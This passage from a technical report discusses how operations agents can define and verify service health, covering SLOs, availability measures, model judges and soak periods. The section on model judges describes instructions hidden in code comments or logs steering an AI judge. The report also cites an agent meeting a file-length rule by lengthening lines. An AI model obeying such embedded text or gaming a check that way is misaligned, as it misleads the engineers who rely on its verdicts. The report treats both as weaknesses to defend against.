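              query: sum(http_requests_total{host="checkout",status!~"5.."})
        total:
          metricSource:
            type: Prometheus
            spec:
              query: sum(http_requests_total{host="checkout"})
  timeWindow:
    - duration: 30d
      isRolling: true
  budgetingMethod: Occurrences
  objectives:
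    - target: 0.999
```

The two queries count the good requests and all requests in Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system. `isRolling: true` means the period is always the last 30 days. The alternative is a calendar period, which restarts on a fixed date.

With `Occurrences`, the program counts requests. With `Timeslices`, it divides the period into short slices and counts those in which the service was good enough. The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the checkout is down for 44 minutes at night, when it receives a tenth of its average traffic. By requests, the outage causes about 3,060 failures and uses 10% of the budget. By one-minute slices, 44 of 43,200 are bad, which is just over the 0.1% allowed, so the checkout misses its target. The verdicts differ because counting slices measures only how long the outage lasted, while counting requests also reflects how many shoppers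 it affected.

The file leaves open several things an agent needs to know. The queries determine which requests count and where they are measured, but OpenSLO treats them only as text to pass on to Prometheus. The format has no field for what to conclude when a query returns nothing, so it can't express the verdict "unknown". A team can put burn-rate rules in its alert policies, but the format has no place for what an agent may do in response or how much of the budget it may risk. The length of the period can also be unclear. In June 2024 a user opened an issue with OpenSLO asking for the specification to distinguish explicitly between a month and 30 days. For the checkout, a calendar month allows 28,000 failures in a 28-day February and 31,000 in March.

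Two tools may also support different parts of the format. Dash0, a monitoring product, accepts OpenSLO definitions but supports only 28-day rolling windows and `Occurrences`, and it doesn't support alert policies. It would reject the file above because of the 30-day window. If the shop changed the window to 28 days, its budget would shrink to 28,000 failures, and a total outage of 42 minutes would miss the target, though it meets the 30-day one.

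### How agent products use SLOs

Azure SRE Agent can start from an SLO but doesn't need one. Microsoft's *Incident management* lists alerts from Azure Monitor, the cloud's monitoring service, as the agent's default source of incidents, and Microsoft explains elsewhere that the agent sees every alert that fires, whatever signal triggered it. An alert on burn rate can trigger the agent, and so can one on high processor use. The agent therefore relies on the customer's alerts to notice problems. In January 2026, Microsoft described a case in which an application timed out for its users and no alert fired. The existing rules covered processor load, memory, restarts, error logs and failed jobs, but the fault was in authentication. The agent explained the gap within minutes, but only after a person had noticed the outage and asked.

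In April 2026 Microsoft described SLIs with error budgets and burn-rate alerts as part of Azure Monitor. Microsoft's *Reliability Starter Kit* connects them to the agent in a small demonstration shop, where the target is for 99.5% of checkouts to succeed over a rolling seven days. A script makes about 30% of checkouts fail. An alert fires after two to three minutes, and the agent opens an incident within another minute or two. It then finds the setting that causes the failures and proposes resetting it, but a person has to approve the change.

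The kit creates burn-rate alerts for each SLI, but a separate rule starts the agent when fewer than 95% of checkouts succeed. With a 99.5% target, that threshold is a burn rate of 10. If 4% of checkouts failed, the agent would not start, even though the week's error budget would be gone in 21 hours. The alert resolves automatically about five minutes after the success rate returns to 95%, so an incident could close with 4% of checkouts still failing.

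Delay is a good reason to have a separate rule. The SLI status and error budget that Azure displays can lag by 30 to 60 minutes. The kit's health model combines the SLIs into one state for the whole application, and it uses the latest published values even if they are almost an hour old. An agent that relied on that state could judge the shop healthy well into an outage. The kit sends the health model's own alerts to people, not to the agent.

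Microsoft uses the error budget for the slower decision of whether the team should release new features or stabilise the application. According to the kit's description of the incident, most of a week's budget is gone in ten minutes. At steady traffic, the loss would be about 6%, because a 30% failure rate is a burn rate of 60 and ten minutes is about 0.1% of a week. The larger loss can occur in a demonstration that has just started, because a service that has received little traffic has a small budget. An agent that reads a new service's remaining budget should expect similar swings.

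AWS's documentation connects SLOs to investigations more loosely. *Create an investigation from a CloudWatch Application Signals Service Level Objective (SLO)* explains how a user can select an SLO's metric in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and start an investigation from it. In an example for AWS DevOps Agent from the monitoring company New Relic, the agent is paged because the 95th percentile of a shopping cart's response time has exceeded 500 ms for more than two minutes. This alert uses a fixed threshold and duration, the design that Google's workbook advises against for SLO alerts. According to AWS, other applications and agents can also ask DevOps Agent about operational health. An agent that does so needs to know whether the answer describes the last few minutes or the last month.

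Some vendors now give agents access to the budget. According to an entry of 19 November 2026 in Coralogix's *SLOs* (2026), coding agents can query an SLO's compliance and remaining error budget through MCP, a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. A coding agent could use this to check the checkout's budget before releasing a change. In entries from the same day, Coralogix also introduces SLOs that run by calendar month and start each month with a full budget. If the checkout had been down for 44 minutes on 31 October, an agent checking the next morning would find the full budget available under a calendar-month SLO, but none under a rolling 30-day window. Google prefers rolling windows for measuring users' experience because people don't forget an outage when the month ends.

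## Why is it hard to write down what "reliable" or "maintainable" means?

The shop's availability SLO is exact only because somebody decided to count a request as good unless the server reports its own error. Error budgets don't help with that decision, which is much harder to make for many other qualities. Requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do and how well before anyone builds it, have argued about such qualities for decades.

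### Disputed definitions

Requirements engineers call "the checkout must be reliable" a non-functional requirement. *On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) compares how thirteen standards, books and other sources use the term. Two of them don't define it, and the others contradict each other. One describes non-functional requirements as the nonbehavioral aspects of a system, while a PhD thesis describes them as behavioral properties. Glinz suspects that the thesis contains a typing error nobody had noticed. Some definitions cover only requirements on the whole system, while others include requirements on a single function.

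Glinz also finds the usual rule of thumb too coarse. By that rule, a functional requirement describes what a system does and a non-functional one describes how it behaves. But a particle physicist asked what a detector's software has to do will typically answer first that it must cope with the volume of data, which is a performance requirement.

For an operations agent, the more serious problem is that a requirement can change category when somebody rewords it. Glinz gives three versions of one demand:

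- The system prevents all unauthorised access to customer data. This is a quality, and a program can't check it as it stands.
- The probability that an unauthorised person gets access is below 1 in 100,000. This is still a quality, but now there is a number to measure.
- The database grants access only to users whom it has authorised by user name and password. This is a function, and a program can test it.

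Glinz concludes that the way people express a requirement determines how they can verify it. They can test a required operation and measure a quantity, but they can't directly verify a quality described only in words. For that, they have to rely on the judgment of the people involved, on prototypes, or on metrics derived from the quality. Rewording a requirement to make it testable can also lose part of the original demand. For example, a thief who logs in with a stolen password violates a requirement to prevent unauthorized access, but satisfies a requirement to admit only users who enter a valid password.

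Engineers agree on measuring performance by time, volume, and volume per unit of time. According to Glinz, no other quality has generally agreed measures, so the people involved must first agree on how to measure qualities such as reliability and maintainability. This may be one reason so many health checks measure latency.

Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues use the term softgoal for a goal with no clear-cut test of success. An analyst divides a softgoal into more specific ones, notes which design decisions help or hurt each of them, and judges whether the result is good enough. For the checkout, retrying failed payment calls helps reliability when failures are isolated but hurts it when the payment service is overloaded. This describes engineers' reasoning well, but the last step is still a human judgment, so an agent can compute a verdict only after somebody has replaced "good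 enough" with a threshold.

Leaving these goals out would be worse. Chung and do Prado Leite point out that the problems people want software to solve are mostly non-functional, such as slow processing, high costs and unhappy customers.

### From a sentence to a scenario

*System Quality Attributes*, a section of a textbook on software architecture, calls it "meaningless" to say that a system will be modifiable. Every system is easy to change in some ways and hard to change in others. The same is true of reliability, since a checkout may survive the loss of a server but not the loss of its payment service. The textbook's remedy is the quality attribute scenario, which describes one event and the response to it in six parts. Here is "the checkout must be reliable" as a scenario, with an alternative that the sentence would have allowed equally well:

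| Part | Choice for the checkout | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Source: who or what causes the event | The payment service | A new release of the checkout |
| Stimulus: what happens | Payment calls get no answer | Answers arrive late, or with the wrong amount |
| Environment: under what conditions | Peak traffic, with all copies of the checkout running | At night, with one copy already down |
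| Artifact: which part it affects | The step that takes payment | The whole shop |
| Response: what the system should do | Save the order, tell the shopper that payment is pending, and alert an engineer | Refuse new orders until payment works |
| Response measure: how to judge the response | 99% of saved orders paid within 30 minutes of the payment service's recovery, and nobody charged twice | The payment step working again within 5 minutes |

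The choice of response determines what an agent should do in a payment outage. A checkout that accepts orders without taking payment is working as intended if the shop wants to save orders, and the agent should leave it alone, but the same behaviour is a fault if the shop wants to refuse them. An agent can't tell from the original sentence which response the shop wants.

*Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice*, from the same chapter of the textbook, lists possible values for each part. For availability, a component may fail to answer, fail to answer repeatedly, answer at the wrong time, or answer with an incorrect value. Working through such a list is one way to find gaps like the shop's missing SLI for correctness.

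A scenario covers only one kind of event, so a service needs many of them. According to the textbook, duplicate scenarios are harmless, but a missing one may have more serious consequences. Engineers can use scenarios to test a system, for example by cutting off the payment service in a test environment and checking the response. But a live service also fails in ways nobody listed. To notice those failures, an agent needs a measure that doesn't depend on the cause, usually availability.

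### Measuring availability

Even availability, the share of the time that a service works when people need it, is hard to define, though it seems the easiest quality to pin down. Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, write from their experience at Google that SLOs are "insanely hard to specify". One of their examples is the monthly uptime percentage of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud provider rents out. Somebody has to decide whether the machine counts as up when the provider has allocated it or only when its operating system is running, whether it must be reachable from the internet, and how to test that. The provider also has to decide whether a slow spell counts as an outage if it happens while the machine moves to other hardware.

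*Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice* mentions another convention, that scheduled downtime usually doesn't count as unavailability, even if users are waiting. If the shop adopted it and let its agent schedule maintenance, the agent could take the checkout down at noon without lowering the availability figure.

Even a carefully defined percentage omits things that matter to users. Mogul and Wilkes observe that outages of equal length lower it equally, although a retailer loses far more on Black Friday than on a quiet day in March. It also doesn't distinguish a service that falls slightly short of its target from one that fails completely.

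They distinguish four purposes an SLO can serve: setting the terms of a contract, keeping customers satisfied, telling other engineers what they can build on, and controlling the system. They argue that using one SLO for two purposes is usually a mistake because the right measurements and timescales differ. Missing a contractual SLO triggers refunds, so providers set it to catch rare disasters, and few customers would be happy with a service that only just met it. An operations agent needs an SLO for controlling the system. If a team gives it the contractual one because that is already written down, the agent will tolerate service that drives customers away.

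In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) looked for a better measure of availability for Google's office applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The contract counted time as downtime only when more than 5% of users' requests failed, so an error rate of 5.1% counted the same as 99%, and 5% counted the same as 0.0001%.

The success ratio, the SLI in the shop's availability SLO, has no such threshold. But Hauer and colleagues found that the most active users make about 1,000 times as many requests as typical ones, so they influence the ratio proportionally more. During an outage, some people also stop trying, while some programs retry continuously.

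Their alternative, user-uptime, treats each request as a test of the service from that user's point of view. If a request succeeds, the time until the user's next request counts as uptime. If it fails, that time counts as downtime. Gaps longer than a cutoff count as neither, because the user has probably left. For Gmail the cutoff is 30 minutes, which is longer than 99% of gaps. The measure adds up the time for all users:

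user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

Suppose the checkout is down for six minutes, from minute 4 to minute 10. A shopper sends requests at minutes 0, 2, 4, 10 and 12, and only the one at minute 4 fails. A reseller's ordering program sends requests at the same times but also retries every ten seconds during the outage, so 36 of its requests fail.

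| | Successful requests | Success ratio | Uptime | Downtime | User-uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 4 of 5 | 80% | 6 min | 6 min | 50% |
| Reseller's program | 4 of 40 | 10% | 6 min | 6 min | 50% |
| Both | 8 of 45 | 18% | 12 min | 12 min | 50% |

The shopper and the program experienced the same outage, which lasted six of the twelve minutes. Judged by success ratio, it looks mild for the shopper and catastrophic for the program, and the combined figure mostly reflects the program.

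Hauer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 users during an hour in which every request failed for 15 minutes, so the true availability was 75%. The success ratio and user-uptime both came out around 75%, but user-uptime varied less between runs. When they added retries, the success ratio fell below 75%, while user-uptime stayed close to it.

The same distortions appeared in production. In one large group, 1% of users generated 62% of the requests. In another case, Gmail's success ratio was unusually low for a customer with more than 100,000 users because an outside program that synchronised mailboxes could not handle large ones and kept retrying. Only a handful of users had the problem, and they could still read their email. Google resolved it by contacting the program's vendor. An agent that relied on the success ratio might have restarted parts of Gmail, even though the outside program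 was the cause.

User-uptime would work less well for the checkout than for Gmail. People use email all day, so they usually make another request after one fails. A shopper whose payment fails may never return. The formula measures the time between two requests, so it would then count no downtime, even though this kind of failure costs the shop the most money. Mukherji, an engineer at Pinterest, adapted the measure for that company's services, starting with a version that used only server data.

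An agent could instead judge the checkout by the condition of the machines that run it, but this can also be misleading. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of failure data on web, cloud and gaming services, shows that services people use directly fail less often than the infrastructure beneath them, probably because engineers design these services to tolerate infrastructure failures.

Hauer and colleagues also wanted to distinguish one long outage from many short ones. For every window length w, they find the worst period of that length in the month or quarter:

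MCR(w) = the lowest availability in any window of length w

MCR stands for minimal cumulative ratio. These are the values for two 30-day months in which the checkout is down for 43.2 minutes in total:

| Window length | One outage of 43.2 minutes | An outage of 86.4 seconds at noon every day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 71.2% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 97.6% |
| 1 day | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.9% |

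The monthly figures are equal, but the shorter windows show whether an agent should look for a single event or for something that happens every day at noon. Hauer and colleagues found that two Google products, Drive and the messaging service Hangouts, had the same availability over one month (Google rescaled the published figures to keep the real ones secret). A single episode of about four hours accounted for much of the loss in Hangouts, while Drive had short failures throughout the month.

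In another case from Drive, an attempted fix for one fault caused a second. Availability dropped on day 4, worsened until day 18, and recovered on day 26. On either measure alone, this looked like one long incident. When engineers plotted the two measures together, the curves separated on day 18, because users' programs began reacting differently that day. An agent with only one measure could easily have concluded that its fix was too weak and applied more of it.

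Google took about a year to introduce the measure across its office applications. It spent most of that time deciding which operations should count and whether users could notice when one failed.

### When qualities conflict

A system that is good in one respect is often worse in another. *Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice* notes that refusing all access would be an effective defence if security were the only goal. A definition of health that covers several qualities therefore needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the shop's agent can choose among four configurations of the checkout. The figures are invented. The last two columns show a weighted sum in dollars per day, which adds the hosting cost, $1 for each millisecond of response time, and a charge for each failed request.

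| Option | 99th percentile response time | Failed requests per day | Hosting cost per day | Total at $0.20 per failure | Total at $0.02 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies | 400 ms | 800 | $60 | $620 | $476 |
| Ten copies | 250 ms | 600 | $100 | **$470** | $362 |
| Six copies, no payment retries | 220 ms | 3,000 | $60 | $880 | **$340** |
| Forty copies | 240 ms | 500 | $400 | $740 | $650 |

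A weighted sum always produces a ranking, and the ranking depends on the weights. If each failure is priced at 20 cents, the agent should run ten copies, but below about 3 cents it should stop retrying payments and accept five times as many failures. Few shops could say with confidence whether a failure costs them more or less than 3 cents.

Hard limits are easier to agree on. If the shop requires at most 300 ms, 1,000 failures and $500 a day, ten copies and forty copies both pass. But the limits give the agent no reason to prefer ten, so it could spend four times as much for almost no benefit. If the shop lowers the cost limit to $90, every option fails, and the limits don't show which option is least bad.

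With a strict priority order, the agent compares options on the most important quality and considers the next one only to break a tie. If failures come first, it chooses forty copies and pays an extra $300 a day to prevent 100 failed requests. If latency comes first, it stops retrying payments. Measured values are hardly ever exactly equal, so lower-ranked qualities almost never affect the choice.

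Combining the methods works better here. The agent can first discard options with more than 1,000 failures, then those slower than 300 ms, and choose the cheapest of the rest, which is ten copies. If no option meets a limit, the agent keeps the ones that come closest and continues. The order still reflects the shop's priorities, but the agent stops paying for improvements beyond what the shop needs.

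In *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues (2004) favoured a more general form of the weighted sum, a utility function that assigns a value to every state of a system. The value of response time can then follow a curve instead of changing by a fixed amount per millisecond. They contrasted utility functions with goals that, like the hard limits, only separate acceptable states from unacceptable ones.

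A test of the idea at IBM used two applications that shared three servers. One simulated an electronic trading platform and had a high value if it responded in well under 30 ms. The other was a long-running batch job with a lower value. Whenever demand changed, a program recalculated how to divide the servers to maximize total value. When demand on the trading platform rose so far that even three servers could not make it fast enough, the program gave all three to the batch job. The platform got them back when demand fell.

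This was the right decision according to the utility function, which gave a very slow trading platform about the same value as one that wasn't running. The same function would be wrong for the checkout, because many shoppers will wait two seconds but nobody can buy from a service that is off. Whoever writes a utility function has to think about the values it gives to very slow responses, which matter only in a crisis.

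Walsh and colleagues recognised that people would often find it hard to say how much they value each part of a complex system. Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues worked on allocating resources when those values are imprecise. They used regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Suppose the shop knows only that a failed request costs between 2 and 20 cents. Running ten copies can be at most $22 a day worse than the best option, while removing the retries could be $410 worse. The shop can therefore choose ten copies without settling the exact cost. People can agree on a wide range like this much more easily than on a single weight.

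### Qualities that telemetry doesn't show

All of these methods need a number for each quality, but telemetry doesn't provide one for maintainability. In the textbook's example scenario for modifiability, a developer changes a screen's background to blue and tests the change in less than three hours, with no side effects. Somebody has to make the change to find out whether the system meets this requirement. *Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice* adds that time can be hard to predict, so teams often use a less ideal measure, such as the number of modules a change affects.

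An operations agent can damage maintainability without touching the code. In one incident the shop's agent lengthens a timeout, in another it adds a special request limit for one reseller, and in a third it sends some traffic to a particular copy. Each change improves the SLI that day. After a year, the configuration contains hundreds of exceptions, and the engineers can't tell which ones the checkout still needs. The checkout's telemetry looks healthy throughout, and the harm appears later, when an incident takes longer to resolve or a routine change breaks something.

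Measurements of the code and configuration are available sooner, but they are weak proxies. The five cohesion metrics that Ó Cinnéide and colleagues compared disagreed with each other in more than half of cases. *The future of software engineering*, the summary of the Deer Valley retreat, describes an agent that had to keep files under 500 lines, a common rule for making code easier to read, and did so by making the lines longer.

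Experienced engineers often recognise a poor change even when every measurement looks fine. The retreat's participants called this unwritten expertise latent knowledge. For example, an engineer may remember that a certain error code is a symptom of a deeper infrastructure fault, or that high processor use on one service means somebody should check its database connections first.

The participants proposed giving agents an "agent subconscious", a searchable network of facts drawn from years of post-mortems (written reviews of incidents) and other incident data. Rachel Laycock writes in her account for Thoughtworks that she has seen leaders solve many production problems with their latent knowledge, and asks what happens when they aren't available. Some organisations already draft post-mortems automatically, though people still have to add the context.

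Post-mortems are useful for diagnosis because they connect symptoms with causes, but they are less useful for defining health because people write them after something has gone wrong. Suppose the checkout slows down for ten minutes every Monday while the accounts department runs a report, and the senior engineers all know that it will pass. The slowdown has never caused an incident, so there is no post-mortem. An agent without the engineers' knowledge might roll back a good release every Monday. A team could collect such knowledge by recording each time an engineer looks at an alert and decides to do nothing, and why.

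### Asking a language model to judge

If experts can recognise good work but can't reduce their judgment to a formula, a language model might apply the same judgment from written criteria. *Agentic Fitness Functions*, an August 2026 article on the software site InfoQ by participants in its training programme for architects, describes how this could work. An agentic fitness function is a check in which an AI agent evaluates a change against a rubric, a list of named criteria. It handles only questions that a fixed rule can't settle. Dependency rules, latency limits and security scans still block changes on their own.

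The check has four parts:

- an intent, which names one concern, such as whether the checkout still keeps its payment logic to itself;
- an evidence pack, which limits what the judge may read, for example to the change itself, the relevant design decisions and the results of the fixed checks;
- the judge, which applies the rubric;
- a structured verdict that other programs can read and store.

InfoQ's sample verdict concerns a checkout where a change has made internal payment data visible to other services. The judge gives a score of 0.68 with a confidence of 0.74, names the criterion that the change violates, cites three pieces of evidence, recommends a correction, and issues a warning without blocking the change. It also suggests a fixed rule that would catch the same mistake next time.

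One of the article's three examples is closer to operations. Architects often accept a design because of an assumption, such as low traffic, and record it. An agent periodically compares these assumptions with current metrics, incidents and costs, and tells the architects when one no longer holds. A similar monthly check of the shop's configuration could list the exceptions that no longer have a purpose.

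Before a team acts on the verdicts, InfoQ recommends calibrating the judge on 20 to 50 past changes that architects have already classified as acceptable, risky or unacceptable. The team adjusts the rubric until it understands how often the judge is wrong and how much its answers vary. It repeats the exercise whenever the model, the instructions, the rubric, the tools or the evidence pack changes. The article also lists known weaknesses of model judges. Here they are with examples from the shop:

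| Weakness | Example | InfoQ's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring whichever design it reads first | The old timeout settings win because they come first | Judge both orders and compare |
| Favouring longer explanations | The agent's long justification hides a risky change | Score the evidence and ignore the length of the text |
| Favouring work like its own | The judge and the operations agent use the same model | Use a different model as judge |
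| Giving different answers to the same question | A change passes on one run and fails on the next | Repeat the run and treat variation as low confidence |
| Following instructions hidden in the evidence | A comment tells the judge to skip a criterion | Treat such text only as evidence |
| Criteria that drift over time | The rubric no longer matches the original design decision | Keep versions of the rubric and review every edit |

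The remedy for hidden instructions is less clear than the table suggests, because elsewhere the article tells the judge to ignore instructions in comments and logs "unless those artifacts are explicitly listed as evidence". The change under review is always part of the evidence, so an attacker would put the instructions there. The exposure is wider in operations, where logs often contain text that users typed, so anyone who can place an order could give the judge instructions. A safer rule would have the judge ignore such instructions even in evidence.

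The article describes a small working implementation but reports no measurements of how well its judges perform, so a team that adopts the idea has to calibrate the judges itself. A set of 20 to 50 changes is enough to reveal a bad judge but too small to confirm that a judge is good. If the judge agrees with the architects on 18 of 20 changes, a 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 68% to 99%. With 45 of 50, the interval is still about 78% to 97%. Rare, serious mistakes are harder to assess. If the set contains five unacceptable changes and the judge catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such changes in general.

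Evidence about model judges from other tasks applies only partly here. SREGym, for example, compared model judges with experts, but the benchmark injects the faults itself, so there is a known correct diagnosis. There is no such answer for whether a configuration has become too hard to maintain, and two senior engineers may well disagree. InfoQ recommends asking a person when judges disagree, rather than averaging their scores.

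For an operations agent, a model judge is probably most useful before a change that no fixed rule covers. Switching off the fraud check, for example, would pass even the corrected `checkout_latency`. A judge could catch this if its rubric covered the removal of protections the shop relies on and the evidence pack explained what the switch does. InfoQ recommends turning recurring findings into fixed rules. The shop could then forbid its agent to turn off the fraud check and would no longer need a model to judge that change.

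## How can an agent tell whether its own action has worked?

Suppose the checkout slows down at 10:00, the shop's agent rolls back the latest release at 10:04, and `checkout_latency` returns HEALTHY at 10:10. The rollback may have fixed the checkout, or the checkout may have recovered by itself, and the function would return HEALTHY in either case. To tell whether the rollback worked, the agent has to estimate what would have happened without it.

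### Other explanations for a green verdict

Many faults clear on their own, as when a burst of traffic ends or the platform restarts a crashed program. Suppose 60% of the shop's latency alerts clear within ten minutes whatever anyone does. An agent that responds to each alert by restarting a copy of the checkout will record a 60% success rate even if the restarts achieve nothing. It may then rely on that record next time, as the agent did in Microsoft's memory-alert example.

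*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances of this kind to its test incidents. In runs with noise, two random disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each, alongside the fault the agent had to fix. The agents always treated the first plausible anomaly as the target failure. An agent that acts on a two-minute disturbance will see it disappear and can easily credit its own action.

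Another agent may also have acted. The payment team's agent might have repaired the payment service at 10:05. *The future of software engineering* warns that one agent's fix can also trigger another agent's correction, and that the cycle can escalate. Agents that weigh trade-offs differently can make a system oscillate. The summary's only example, the agent that lengthened lines to meet a file limit, involves a single agent, so the warning is based on the participants' judgment.

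It is easy to construct a case in which two agents keep undoing each other's changes. Suppose one agent keeps the checkout's response time under 300 ms and another keeps hosting under $90 a day. With six copies of the checkout service, responses are too slow, and with ten, hosting costs too much. The first agent therefore adds four copies, the second removes them, and each sees its own check pass after every action. A shared record of changes would reveal this cycle, which neither check shows.

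Finally, the action may have moved the harm somewhere else. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt host had a new identity that no longer matched a central registry of trusted hosts, so clients couldn't get their data. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved", although the registry still held the outdated trust record. Others corrected the record but made a second host unreachable, so retrieving data still failed. The benchmark distinguished these outcomes by running 15 checks. A single check on the trust record would have passed the agents that cut off the second host.

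### Comparing with a prediction, a control group or normal running

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing failures on purpose to learn how a system copes, as Netflix does with Chaos Monkey. Engineers begin an experiment with a steady-state hypothesis, which predicts that a measurable output indicating normal behaviour will stay the same with and without the fault. They then cause the fault and look for a difference that would disprove the prediction. Netflix's best-known measure is how many times per second viewers start a video.

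An operations agent can write down a similar prediction before it acts. For the rollback, it might be:

- The share of requests answered within 300 ms returns to 99% within five minutes.
- Completed orders per minute stay within 10% of the figure for the same time last week.
- Error rates in the payment and warehouse services don't rise.

The first line checks for the intended effect, and the other two check for harm elsewhere. Counting completed orders would show that an agent was rejecting four out of five shoppers, but not that it had turned off the fraud check, because every order would still succeed.

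Such a prediction still compares the system before and after the action, so it can come true merely because the fault cleared by itself at the right moment. Canary analysis instead compares two groups at the same time. Engineers send a small share of traffic to copies of the program with the change (the canary) and an equal share to copies without it (the baseline). In 2018 Netflix and Google released Kayenta, an open-source program that automates the comparison. Netflix starts fresh baseline copies together with the canary, because a program that has run for days may use memory differently from a new one.

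Kayenta uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare each metric. The test uses only the order of the readings, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result. It pairs every canary reading with every baseline reading and counts the pairs in which the canary's is higher. Five readings from each group give 25 pairs. If the change has no effect, the ten readings can fall in 252 equally likely arrangements, and one group lies entirely above the other in only two of them, or 0.8% of the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference requires one group to be higher in at least 23 of the 25 pairs. This calculation assumes independent readings, but readings from successive minutes on the same copy are often similar, so false alarms are more common in practice.

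Kayenta labels each metric as passing, too high or too low, and scores the canary by the percentage that pass. If payment errors rise while 19 other metrics look normal, the canary still scores 95. A team can mark payment errors as critical so that a failure on that metric rejects the canary regardless of the others.

The shop's agent could investigate the memory leak with a canary. It restarts two copies, one with the new release and one with the old. Both begin with free memory, so the restart can't explain any later difference between them. If memory use grows only in the copy with the new release, that release causes the leak.

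In a serious outage, this method prolongs the problem for shoppers sent to the baseline while the agent collects data. It also fails when the problem lies in something all the copies depend on. If all six are waiting for the same overloaded payment service, changing one copy's settings barely reduces the load, and both groups look equally bad.

An agent can also compare a system's behavior with how it normally runs. Perkins, Kim and colleagues built an early example, ClearView, described in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009). ClearView observed a program during normal use and learned invariants, which are conditions that always held, such as one variable never exceeding another. When a monitor detected a failure, ClearView looked for invariants that failing runs violated and generated patches to enforce them, for example by changing a variable's value or skipping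 a call. It then watched the patched program and dropped patches that failed to prevent the problem or caused a crash. In a test on Firefox, a hostile team attacked with ten exploits. ClearView blocked all ten and, for seven of them, found patches that let the browser keep working.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set health limits for their test systems in a similar way. Before any trial, they ran each healthy system once and recorded error rates, queue lengths, and response times at both high and low load. They also checked whether data was intact and free of duplicates. They fixed the limits beforehand, so no agent could influence the limits.

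A live service is harder to learn from because nobody can certify that it was healthy during the weeks that supplied the data. A baseline for each hour of the week would treat the checkout's harmless Monday slowdown as normal. But it would also treat a months-old fault as normal and flag Black Friday's traffic as an anomaly.

### How long to watch

The soak period is the time for which an agent watches a system after an action before judging the action. Its minimum length depends on traffic. If a share p of requests fail independently of each other, the chance that n requests in a row succeed is

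(1 − p)ⁿ

The checkout's SLO allows an error rate p of 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that n requests in a row all succeed falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is about 3,000. So after 3,000 requests without a failure, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 0.1%. For other small error rates, n is roughly 3 / p, so a 99.99% target needs 30,000 requests. Reaching 3,000 requests takes 3 minutes at 1,000 requests a minute, 5 hours at 10 a minute, and a little over 4 minutes at the checkout's average rate.

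Good services also have occasional failures. If the checkout's true error rate is 0.05%, half of what the SLO allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without one. An agent that insisted on a perfect run would reject nearly four out of five successful repairs. It can instead tolerate a few failures and watch for longer:

| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Time at 1,000 a minute | Time at 10 a minute |
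|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |

With five failures allowed, the same service passes 57% of the time. The agent has to choose a row in advance, because starting with the first row and moving down after each failure gives a bad service several chances to pass. Trying one fix after another creates the same problem. If ten useless fixes each have a 5% chance of passing the check, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

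The calculation assumes a constant error rate, so it covers only faults that would appear immediately. A restarted checkout with a memory leak may work perfectly for two hours, so 3,000 clean requests in the first few minutes are not evidence that the leak is gone. The soak period should therefore be at least as long as the suspected fault would take to return. If a fault occurs every day at noon, the agent has to wait until after the next noon.

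Waiting that long doesn't have to delay the mitigation. The agent can restore service at once, leave the incident open, and schedule a later check. It can also measure something closer to the cause, such as whether memory is still growing after 15 minutes. Incident-Arena's graded soak lasts only 180 seconds, but the benchmark also restarts the service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts.

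### When the monitor and the users disagree

A longer soak doesn't help if the agent is watching the wrong signal. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud that its own monitoring did not detect. They define a gray failure by comparing what the system's monitor observes with what an application or person using the system observes:

| | User observes a healthy system | User observes a failure |
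|---|---|---|
| **Monitor observes a healthy system** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **Monitor observes a failure** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure |

In one case, a fault such as a bad driver cut Azure virtual machines off from the network. Azure judged their health by a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program sends to show it is running. The heartbeat travelled through the physical host machine instead of the broken connection, so the monitor reported the virtual machines as healthy until customers complained. When customers rebooted their machines because of the fault, the monitor recorded only the reboots, as brief failures.

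In another case, the automatic recovery made things worse. A storage server was nearly full, but because of a reporting bug, the program that distributed data did not receive this information and kept sending more. The server crashed, rebooted and looked healthy again, although the reboot had freed no space. After several such crashes, Azure removed the server from service. The remaining servers took over its load, more of them ran short of space, and the failures spread. An agent that checked only whether the server had come back would have counted every reboot as a success.

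One faulty component can also affect far more requests than its share of the system suggests. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers, and each answer passes through one of n network switches at random. The chance that it uses one particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ

When a request is sent to 20 servers, each reached through one of 4 switches chosen at random, it has a 99.7% chance of crossing any particular switch. If one switch silently drops some of its data, almost every request is therefore at risk, even though the other three work. Huang and colleagues point out that adding switches can lower availability, because it raises the chance that at least one is faulty in this way.

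"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" says from experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but gives no count. Its main remedy is to make what the monitor measures closer to what users experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers along the paths that applications use, though too much test traffic would burden a system that is already struggling. It also recommends combining observations from many places, since a fault may be invisible from any one of them.

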